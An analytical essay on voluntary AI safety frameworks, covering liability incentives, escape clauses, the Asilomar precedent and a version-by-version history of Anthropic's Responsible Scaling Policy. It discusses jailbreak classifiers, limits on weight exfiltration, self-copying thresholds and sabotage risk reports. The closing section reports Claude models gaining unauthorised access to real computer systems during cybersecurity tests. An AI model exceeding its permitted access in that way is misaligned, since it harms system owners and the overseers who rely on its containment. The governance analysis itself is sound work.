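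| Precautions | Their cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage | Developer's total under strict liability | Developer's total under negligence, if "advanced" is reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m | $200m |

Under strict liability, the developer does best with basic precautions, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced precautions as reasonable care, adopting them becomes the developer's cheapest choice because it then escapes liability. Companies that adopt these precautions early could help make them the legal standard.

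On these figures, negligence liability gives the developer some incentive to adopt the comprehensive precautions too, but not enough. Ramakrishnan calls the incentive significant, but the comprehensive precautions cost $190 million more than the basic ones and save at most $50 million in expected liability. Even if courts required them, the developer would do better to keep to the basic ones and risk being held liable. This calculation leaves out damage to the developer's reputation and its managers' fear of ruin, which might well change the answer.

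Courts look at what companies do, so a promise alone does not set the standard. A rule that every company publishes but none follows would be poor evidence of reasonable practice. Courts can also find that a whole industry's habits are unreasonable. A careful company that drops a safeguard can weaken the standard, because it makes it easier for others to call the safeguard optional.

Liability may even discourage the testing that companies promise in their frameworks. Ramakrishnan points out that a record of careful testing can help a company show that it took care, but can also show that it knew about a danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Both uses appear in a suit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine. OpenAI cites its testing and published safety scorecard in its defence, while the complaint alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.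 Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough by itself and that governments urgently need to regulate before harm occurs.

### The alternative is usually no rule

In most places, for most of the period since 2023, the realistic alternative to a company's own rule has been no specific rule, though critics often compare company rules with good laws. Ramakrishnan calls the existing regulation of how companies develop and release AI models "anemic". If a company holds off because its rule would be imperfect, that doesn't lead a legislature to pass a better one.

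General law still applies to AI where no specific rule exists. Wildeford cites a political consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. American regulators fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 law on automated calls, and fined the company that carried the calls $1 million. They acted only after the calls had gone out, which is tolerable for a robocall. The collapse of a Pennsylvania dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Wildeford contrasts disasters like this, from which people can learn, with an AI catastrophe so large that nobody would be able to write a law afterwards.

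The argument has also weakened because California and New York have since passed laws that require leading developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. Companies still decide much of what their frameworks contain, so their choices matter, but they are no longer the only source of safety rules.

A bad rule could also be worse than none if it persuades people that somebody has dealt with the danger. A published threshold can look reassuring even when nobody has tested whether the promised safeguard works. An imperfect rule is better than no rule only if its safeguards reduce risk more than the false comfort increases it. A rule that requires companies to run tests and publish the results seems likely to meet that condition, since the results can alarm people as well as reassure them, but it is much less clear that a general statement of good intentions would.

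### Are the pledges publicity?

Some critics think that early pledges are mostly advertising, or "safety washing", and that companies make bold commitments while the public is worried and withdraw them when they become inconvenient.

Wildeford, who supports voluntary commitments, offers Google as evidence for the charge. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021 it took part in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, which Wildeford reads as a turn back towards national security work. It later dismissed employees who protested. In early 2025 Google removed the commitment, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation.

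This is good evidence that a company can abandon a prominent pledge and survive the criticism, but weaker evidence that Google never meant it. The pledge lasted about seven years, and Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified. A company can make a promise sincerely and break it later, as one would expect from the Ulysses argument.

The timing of the safety frameworks is consistent both with companies seeking attention and with companies keeping their word. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all published one around the Paris summit of February 2025. Critics might also point out that governments and journalists were watching then, but the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had agreed to publish by the summit.

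Defenders of pledges can accept that some are made for show and still argue that publishing them is useful. Employees can quote a published commitment to their managers, journalists can ask about it and researchers can score the company against it. Google's critics could describe its change of course clearly because the company had written down what it would not do. Without the pledge, they could have objected to military contracts but could not have reported a broken promise.

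This reply is weak for pledges so vague that nobody can tell when a company has broken them. Even a precise pledge's effect depends heavily on who is watching. Wildeford thinks companies take damage to their reputations seriously only if governments and the public keep watching, and that they may face no consequences at all if nobody does.

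## The case for early rules that are meant to be rewritten

A company can publish a rule that it expects to get partly wrong, say so, and explain how it will correct the mistakes. The best-known argument for doing this is the essay Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2024, a month before he joined Anthropic. He has a fairly direct interest in the conclusion, because the essay defends the kind of policy Anthropic already had and he is married to the company's president, as he disclosed. Readers can still check his reasons without trusting him.

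### Rules released like products

AI companies release models before they fully understand them, then fix problems in the next version. Karnofsky wants them to treat safety rules the same way. He compares an early if-then commitment to a "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough in it to try out. He contrasts this approach with two proposals to wait, one to stop AI development until risk management can give high assurance and the other to delay regulation while development continues without restrictions. Neither looks attractive if risk management takes decades to mature.

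Companies were already describing their frameworks as provisional. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and its framework a "living document". Anthropic presented its first policy as a best guess that would almost certainly need correcting. Google DeepMind's framework listed additions the company hoped to make. Karnofsky grants that such documents are vague and offer little justification for their choices. He thinks critics would do more good by asking how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its main open questions and eventually resolves them.

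His list of questions about chemical and biological weapons shows what this might involve. Which steps in making a weapon could a model help with, and for which weapons? Which kinds of attacker would gain, and by how much? How could anyone tell which models give that help? What would stop a thief from retraining a stolen model to provide it? A framework written in 2024 could reasonably leave all these questions open. If the third version left them open in the same words, outsiders could tell that the company had learned little despite the updates.

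The number of revisions is a much weaker measure, because a company could revise its rules every three months and loosen something each time. It helps to set aside changes in wording and ask what the company had learned that justified each change in what a commitment requires.

The comparison with products is also imperfect because safety rules get lopsided feedback. If a rule is too strict, researchers lose weeks or a customer's harmless question gets blocked, and somebody soon complains. If a rule is too lax, usually nothing happens for a long time, and then something very bad may happen. A company that revises its rules in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them, even if nobody intends it to. It can offset this by paying outsiders to look for failures and by recording near misses. The imbalance is also a reason to start with a rule that is somewhat too strict, because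 people are more likely to notice that mistake.

### Reviews, expiry dates and promises about procedure

The simplest tool is a scheduled review. A yearly review may be too infrequent for AI, so a company could also promise one before it trains any model well beyond its current best. The timing of the review probably matters more than its frequency. If a company changes a threshold after seeing the test results of a model it wants to sell, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or is serving its own interests. They have much less reason for suspicion if the company makes the change while no model is awaiting release, then applies the new threshold to the next model whatever the tests show. For much the same reason, medical researchers register a trial's outcome measures before it begins.

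An expiry date puts more pressure on the company, because the rule lapses unless somebody acts. But if the company is then free to do as it likes, its managers can get rid of an inconvenient threshold by failing to renew it. A better design would make the company more restricted when a rule lapses. For example, a threshold might expire after a year, and the company would promise not to release a more capable model until it had adopted a replacement threshold. Delay would then hold up the release, so the people who want it would have a reason to get the new rule written.

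A company can also make promises about procedure instead of outcomes. A promise not to release a model that can do X without safeguard Y goes wrong if X turns out to be harmless or Y useless. New knowledge is much less likely to discredit a promise to test every model for X, publish the findings and give reasons for releasing it. However, a company can keep that promise to the letter and still release a dangerous model.

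The two kinds of promise can work together, and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks for both. METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helped devise the policies that companies later adopted. It wanted companies to state which abilities would make further development unsafe, what protections they relied on, how they would catch early warnings and whether they were prepared to pause. They were also to show how outsiders could check that they were keeping their word, and how they would prevent rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

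### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a company set a commitment aside under stated conditions, usually when a less careful rival is catching up. METR recommended one because safety policies could otherwise slow down careful companies while careless ones raced ahead, leaving the most advanced models with the people least worried about them.

METR's version has demanding conditions. A company may continue past its own limits, "in some scenarios", if it believes the risk from other developers is unacceptably high and it has exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It must then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause, that its work is no longer safe, and that the danger is immediate. It must also continue testing as before and keep working with governments on limits that would cover every developer,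 including itself.

So a company can get out of the commitment, but only by admitting something few companies would want to admit. Without that requirement, the clause would simply permit companies to stop. Its weakness is that METR's wording doesn't require the company to tell the public.

Anthropic put a milder clause in the second version of its policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes the clause, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The justification was that Anthropic would then be adding only a small amount of risk. Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and invest heavily in urging the US government to regulate. METR wanted the company to lobby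 before it used the clause, but Anthropic promised to lobby afterwards.

The words "about to" could also cause trouble, because companies know little about one another's unreleased models. If two companies have the same clause, each can conclude that the other is about to cross the line without safeguards, and lower its own in response while still following its policy. A trigger that an outside body could verify would make this less likely.

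Karnofsky has since become less confident in METR's wording. The wording depends on a company at some point knowing that its models are dangerous and being able to say so convincingly. A company in his grey zone, which can't show that the risk is low or that it is high, would have nothing definite to report. He also thinks nobody would have acted if a company had invoked its clause in the political climate of early 2026.

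### What happened after Asilomar

The usual precedent for early, provisional rules comes from biology. In the early 1970s researchers learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, often a gut bacterium. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments.

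In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but that some experiments would have to wait. Experiments that seemed more dangerous would require stronger physical barriers and bacteria less able to survive outside the laboratory. The conference's published statement also said that protection should be greater at the beginning and change as methods improved and people reassessed the risks.

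The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines on this model in June 1976. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to turn into one that could cause an epidemic. Other researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and several more times later. By the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care.

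Asilomar is good evidence against the claim that early rules always persist. The scientists wrote their rules knowing very little, the rules turned out to be much too strict, and the NIH began to loosen them within three years. Asilomar's scale of precautions was also, in effect, a set of if-then commitments, with laboratory containment as the safeguard.

The precedent fits AI companies less well because the laboratories that started the process could not change the NIH guidelines themselves. The NIH, a public agency, revised them using an advisory committee and published proposals, and it could withhold grants from institutions that broke them. The guidelines did not bind private companies, which followed them voluntarily. Even with an agency in charge, competition put pressure on scientists to break the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone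 the rat insulin gene, used a ring of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

The biologists could also test their worst fear fairly directly, by exposing mice to the bacteria under containment. There is no equally good test of whether a model would help a novice cause an epidemic or work against its operators. The organisers had also narrowed the problem by leaving biological warfare off the agenda, whereas deliberate misuse is one of the main worries for AI companies.

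Finally, the NIH had the easier task of loosening its rules. The danger proved smaller than people had feared, so nearly everyone bound by the rules wanted the change. AI companies may have to tighten their rules as models become more capable, against the wishes of people who would lose money by it, and Asilomar offers little guidance about that. It is also unclear whether the early precautions prevented a disaster, because one may never have been possible. Still, the episode shows that a field can begin with strict rules, learn that they are unnecessary and drop most of them without much lasting harm to the research.

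### Is a promise that can change a commitment?

After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that a company has not committed itself to pause under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. He compares such a commitment to a website's privacy policy. Suppose the site tells a worried user that its policy clearly forbids passing private messages to third parties. A week later, it uses a clause that lets it amend the policy, and sends the messages out. The user would feel deceived, and it wouldn't help much to point out that the policy had been clear when they asked.

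The objection has force because people relied on the promise. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, according to thezvi's roundup of the dispute. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* used similar language. It described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called "our commitment to pause" perhaps its most notable feature.

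Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, adds that staff used these commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more open to strict ones. If he is right, the policy did some harm before anyone revised it, because people trusted it as a firm promise while Anthropic remained free to change it.

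Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he calls unworkable and says the company should never have published. But he also thinks a company that breaks a promise for good reasons still has to answer for having made it. When Anthropic's staff began to describe the new policy's contents as commitments too, he suggested they say "intending" instead.

Some Anthropic employees have answered him. Evan Hubinger, who had told a critic in the earlier debate that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", says he was describing what the text said, not denying that it might change. This is a rather weak defence, since the critic had asked when the company would actually pause. Drake Thomas concedes more, telling Ó hÉigeartaigh that the company's early language and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed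 poor judgement. He still thinks people should hold Anthropic to its published policy while that policy is in force. He also defends the original experiment, because a company that voluntarily tries a rule and finds it works badly has at least not written the mistake into law.

A stronger reply is that a rule can be open to change and still bind. A parliament can repeal any statute, but statutes still bind people because those people can't repeal them alone. A company's rule is empty if the company can change it alone, immediately and for any reason. The company can give up part of that freedom by accepting notice periods and outside review, or by promising that no loosened rule will apply to a model already in testing. It can then weaken a threshold without breaking its word only if it follows the agreed process.

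This reply works only if the amendment procedure is harder for the company to change than the thresholds are. Otherwise the company could remove the outside reviewer and then loosen the thresholds. Preferably, someone outside the company should have a say over changes to the procedure.

How a company labels its promises also matters. A policy could mark each item as fixed, open to revision by a stated procedure, or only an intention. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly does this. According to GovAI, the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned some of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, but didn't lower any of the protections it already had. Outsiders now have fewer promises to rely on, but they are less likely to mistake an intention for a promise.

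### A small model of the three positions

Some arithmetic can show what advocates of waiting, fixed rules and revisable rules disagree about. The numbers below are made up for illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose a company can adopt a safety rule in the first of two periods or wait. Without a rule in that period, there is a 5% chance of a harm that causes a loss of 100. An early rule prevents this harm, but complying with it causes a loss of 1. By the second period the technology has changed, and there is a 40% chance that the early rule still fits it. Having no rule or a misfitting one then causes a loss of 20. A company that can revise its rule loses 2 by correcting a misfit.

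Two more probabilities describe how companies behave:

- *v* is the probability that a company which waits then fails to adopt a rule later.
- *w* is the probability that a company which may revise its rule guts it, leaving it no better than a missing one.

The expected costs are as follows:

- Waiting: 0.05 × 100 + 20*v* = 5 + 20*v*
- A fixed rule: 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 13
- A revisable rule: 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 20*w* = 2.2 + 20*w*

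Revising beats waiting when 2.2 + 20*w* is less than 5 + 20*v*, which means when *w* is below *v* + 0.14. It beats a fixed rule when *w* is below 0.54. A fixed rule beats waiting when *v* is above 0.4. Each of the three positions can come out best, depending on how companies behave:

| *v* (never adopts a rule) | *w* (guts its rule) | Waiting | Fixed rule | Revisable rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
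| 0.3 | 0.2 | 11 | 13 | 6.2 | Revisable |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 7 | 13 | 12.2 | Waiting |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 19 | 13 | 14.2 | Fixed |

The result also depends on how likely the early harm is. If its probability is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the expected loss from waiting is only 1 + 20*v*, and revising is better only when *w* is below *v* − 0.06, meaning that a company must be distinctly less likely to gut a rule than to neglect to adopt one. If the probability is above 0.022, revising is better even when the two kinds of failure are equally likely.

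The model favors early rules by assuming that they prevent all of the early harm. A rough first version might prevent only half of it. At the original probability of 0.05, the company would then bear another 2.5 in expected harm, and revising would beat waiting only when *w* was below *v* + 0.015, so the early rule would lose nearly all of its initial advantage. The model also treats a gutted rule as no worse than a missing one, which ignores the false comfort it might give. On the other side, the model assumes that a fixed rule stays fixed, but a voluntary one may not.

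Fixed rules do badly here mainly because they so often stop fitting. If a rule had a 0.9 chance of still fitting, the loss would be 3 if it were fixed and 1.2 + 20*w* if it were revisable, so fixing it would be better whenever *w* was above 0.09. This supports fixing the duty to test and report, which is likely to suit later models too, while leaving thresholds easier to change.

For most of the numbers in between, the dispute depends mostly on *w* and *v*. Habryka is in effect arguing that *w* is high, because a company free to rewrite its rule will do so when the rule becomes expensive. People who want early commitments usually believe that *v* is high, because a company is least willing to restrain itself once it has a dangerous model to sell. Both could be right. The commercial pressure that leads a company to gut a rule would also lead it to put off adopting one, so *w* and *v* probably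 rise together, and the gap between them matters more than the size of either. Evidence about *w* has to come from how companies have revised their frameworks and how often the revisions weakened them. Evidence about *v* is harder to get, because when a company never adopts a rule, there is no broken promise to observe.

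## How Anthropic's policy fared as its models advanced

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of the safety frameworks, so it offers the longest record of what happens to early commitments as the technology advances. The company has issued nine versions since September 2023, while its models went from answering questions in a chat window to browsing the web, running code and carrying out long tasks. Most of the record comes from Anthropic, which wrote the rules, judged the test results and explained the changes.

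### What the first version required

Version 1.0 of the policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Level 2 applied to the models available at the time. Level 3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft, mainly because a more capable model might help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left level 4 and above mostly blank but promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.

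The first version of the policy, as quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, therefore committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for their level. GovAI notes one narrow exception, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

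Anthropic also committed to testing its models every three months and spending 1% of compute on elicitation, or trying to draw out a model's full abilities. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold buffer, so that Anthropic would know of a danger while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. Anthropic measured this buffer in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as the amount of computing.

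### The first year's lessons

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with version 2.0. It had reviewed its own compliance and found several shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). The latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track compliance.

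The main changes to testing, with the reasons from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), were these:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between full tests | Three months | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after training | Teams were testing often instead of testing well |
| Showing that a model is below a threshold | Tests specified in advance | A reasoned case based on current tests | Fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too strict |
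| Margin below the threshold | Sixfold buffer | Informal estimates | Nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence |
| A model that can copy itself and keep itself running | Triggers level 3 safeguards | Triggers more tests and faster preparation | At the levels first considered, the ability did not call for level 3 |

Anthropic added requirements too. It set a new threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and it began to write formal reports on its models' abilities and its safeguards. But it also widened the exception to the duty to pause, so that it might not have to pause if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

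These changes are fairly good evidence that early rules should be provisional. Anthropic had to try quarterly testing to learn that it crowded out better testing, and the threshold for self-copying had always been a placeholder. But after Anthropic missed a three-month deadline by three days, it responded by doubling the interval, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

The loss of the buffer was more serious. If a model is fully tested at each fourfold increase and barely passes with a sixfold margin, it will still be below the threshold at its next test. If the real margin is threefold, the model can cross the threshold between tests. Anthropic was right to stop claiming a margin it could not measure, but it might have compensated by testing more often.

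### Level 3 arrives

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in the spring of 2025. In version 2.1, on 31 March, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split its AI research threshold into a lower one, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, for models that could dramatically accelerate progress.

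In the same revision, less than two months before it needed level 3, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It explained that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The explanation is plausible, but the original promise had mattered to the policy's defenders. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had insisted that the conditions for a pause were clear, had cited the commitment to have halting conditions ready for the models after level 3.

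Version 2.2, which followed on 14 May, narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who might themselves steal the model weights, and insiders working for a state. Until then Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft.

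Then, later that month, Anthropic switched on the level 3 safeguards, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest models posed little biological risk. According to plans it had published in 2024, the protections against misuse would have four layers:

- controls on who could use the model with fewer restrictions;
- classifiers, which are AI filters that read requests and answers as they pass and block dangerous ones;
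- slower monitoring that looked at suspicious use in more detail;
- a procedure for finding new jailbreaks and closing them quickly.

For security, Anthropic concentrated on limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Because a large model's weights make a very large file, the limit would make them take longer to copy out and a thief easier to catch.

Karnofsky recalls that Anthropic's staff disagreed about what level 3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others read it less strictly, and he thinks Anthropic probably met their version even without the limits on outgoing data. Anthropic adopted the less strict reading in version 2.2, just as the standard was about to apply. Mowshowitz complains that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". Anthropic's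 argument about insiders may well be correct, but it would have been easier to trust if the company had made it a year earlier.

Even so, level 3 is the best example of an early commitment that worked. Anthropic had named the danger before its models posed it, and had working classifiers by the time it could no longer rule the danger out. Anthropic (2026) says the costs to its business were reasonable. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

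The policy did much less to settle how dangerous the models were. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge without being shown to be dangerous, which put them in Karnofsky's grey zone. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

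The trigger arguably worked because it did not require Anthropic to demonstrate the danger. Anthropic acted when it could no longer show that the risk was low, although someone who favors waiting could say it spent heavily on a danger it never demonstrated. It was able to act because the safeguard was ready and fairly cheap. The same precaution becomes much more expensive if the safeguard does not exist.

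### The trouble with levels 4 and 5

Karnofsky says people generally took levels 4 and 5 to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps resisting jailbreaks by them. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protections in that time unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect was similar.

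This changed how people worked. The push for level 3 had been urgent and focused. For level 4, as Karnofsky describes it, staff could either bet on projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security step by step and hope the requirement would not take effect soon. The consequences of a pause also put pressure on anyone assessing a model.

Under Anthropic's policy at the start of February 2026, if a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for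 future models whether or not they crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with one that contained neither that threshold nor the duty to make an affirmative case.

Outsiders can't tell whether the February judgement was sound, because a company under pressure to find its model safe would have announced much the same thing as one that was honestly unsure. But they did get the sabotage report, since Anthropic had separately promised to publish one without waiting for a clear answer. That favors duties to report over duties that begin only when a company declares its own model dangerous.

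Anthropic considered defining its levels 4 and 5 so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. To illustrate how hard the requirements were, it quoted RAND's 2024 statement that RAND's highest security level, level 5, was "currently not possible". RAND's level 5 is a less apt comparison than it looks, because the safeguards Anthropic now recommends for the most dangerous models roughly match RAND's level 4.

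The early rule was a poor forecast of what Anthropic could build in time, but that may not mean the rule was wrong. Its case differs from that of the compute thresholds, which reasoning models made less informative. Anthropic still thinks the danger is real and that strong protection against it would be right if every company adopted it. Anthropic judged the requirement too burdensome for one company, but a duty to pause is meant for cases in which a company can't build the safeguard in time. People who favor early commitments predicted that a company would become unwilling to keep them at about this point.

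Karnofsky argues that a lone pause would not have made anyone safer. Some rivals would have treated it as an opportunity, he says, and without compelling evidence of danger the public would have thought Anthropic was raising a false alarm. If he is right, Anthropic's mistake was promising to pause alone, and the company could have seen that in 2023 without knowing anything about later models.

### What replaced the duty to pause

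Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that general commitment. Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on what every developer does, so if one stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

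The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. If a model could help an expert-backed team create a weapon far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic would extend its level 3 protections to more kinds of request, study the most likely routes to such a weapon and share its findings with policymakers. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak such a model or use stolen weights to do catastrophic harm.

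A duty to hold models back survives in an appendix, in a much narrower form:

| Versions | When Anthropic must hold back | When the duty gives way |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | It cannot meet the safeguards for the model's level | An extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | It lacks the safeguards that a threshold requires | A rival has crossed the threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 onwards | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, no rival will soon have one, and it lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
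| 3.0 onwards | All rivals with such models can show that they contain the risk, and Anthropic has not matched them | Anthropic matches them |

The duty does not cover the case that worries people most, a careless rival close behind. In the first of the two new situations, it also ends as Anthropic's lead shrinks. If Anthropic were eight months ahead and its rivals kept working, it would have to hold back for less than eight months, whether or not it had found its safety argument by then. "Highly capable" originally meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one, so a model that helped people make terrible weapons without speeding up research that much would not trigger either duty.

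Anthropic replaced the old duty to stop with new duties to publish. Besides its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers released models, as well as unreleased models that the company already uses internally and that pose significant extra risk. In it, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the company goes ahead partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must also compare itself with those rivals and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. A report that uses this justification needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

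Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They see the report with almost nothing removed and publish their criticisms. Anthropic must commission a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't assess the risk themselves. The company said it was already running pilots. Karnofsky attributes the high bar to a lack of established organisations to do the work.

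### Broken promise or honest correction?

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. How much people relied on this is harder to establish. Habryka says employees told him they were ready to pause if they could not secure the company against state-backed hacking, which is close to the level 4 problem on which the policy later broke down. Habryka thinks such assurances helped senior staff win acceptance for working at a company in the AI race.

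Mowshowitz sees a pattern, because many people had earlier understood that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and some made major life decisions on that basis. When Anthropic did so, they were told that it had never strictly promised not to. Ruben Bloom, another critic he quotes, says employees first reassured him that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and later reassured him by pointing to its scaling policy.

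Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who made which promises and who planned their lives around them. He also thinks that waiting until the last moment to change the policy would have sent a worse signal to rivals. Mowshowitz agrees on the second point. He would rather Anthropic admit that it won't keep a commitment than quietly rewrite it before a release, though he still wants the company to face consequences for having made it. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, concedes that the company misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026, and argues that the new transparency promises still matter to some extent.

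GovAI's two analysts began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the third. Because they had already thought a pause unlikely, they saw dropping the commitment as a smaller loss than some critics did. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other leading company explains its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

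The analysts' preference for the third option rests partly on a weak comparison. They worry that an escape clause would tempt Anthropic to argue that it was adding only a little to the total risk, but Anthropic can make the same argument in its Risk Reports, though with more explanation and approval from the board and the trust. Their list of missing promises is more useful. Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would have required it to stop while rivals continued. The analysts also complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

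As GovAI describes it, Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if competitors are careful or far behind. When information about rivals is poor, as it usually is, the company keeps the safeguards it started with.

### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. Version 3.1, in April, states that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2, later that month, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers, which is a real check on management if the trust uses it.

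In version 3.3, in May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in a way that is hard to classify as tighter or looser. A model used to cross the threshold by significantly helping a capable team. Now it must be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists, which looks like a higher bar. But Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm it had in mind, from catastrophes far worse than COVID-19 to ones at least comparable with it.

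The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to write. Version 3.0 left unclear whether Anthropic meant a doubling of AI progress or of researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets the threshold at the point where either models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain.

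AI could do more and more of the research while other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic says this would not count as a doubling, because the trend might continue. That makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but less so for triggering protections against sabotage, since a company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers without any acceleration. The remaining duties to hold back also apply only to models above this threshold, so each change to the definition changes when they can take effect.

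Anthropic knows its models best, and it still finds the threshold hard to define after nearly three years of work, which is good evidence for waiting. But because Anthropic had published a definition, it had reason to keep clarifying it, and outsiders can compare the versions.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic paused some of its work within months of dropping its general duty to pause. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and an outside tester's misconfigured environment had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing.

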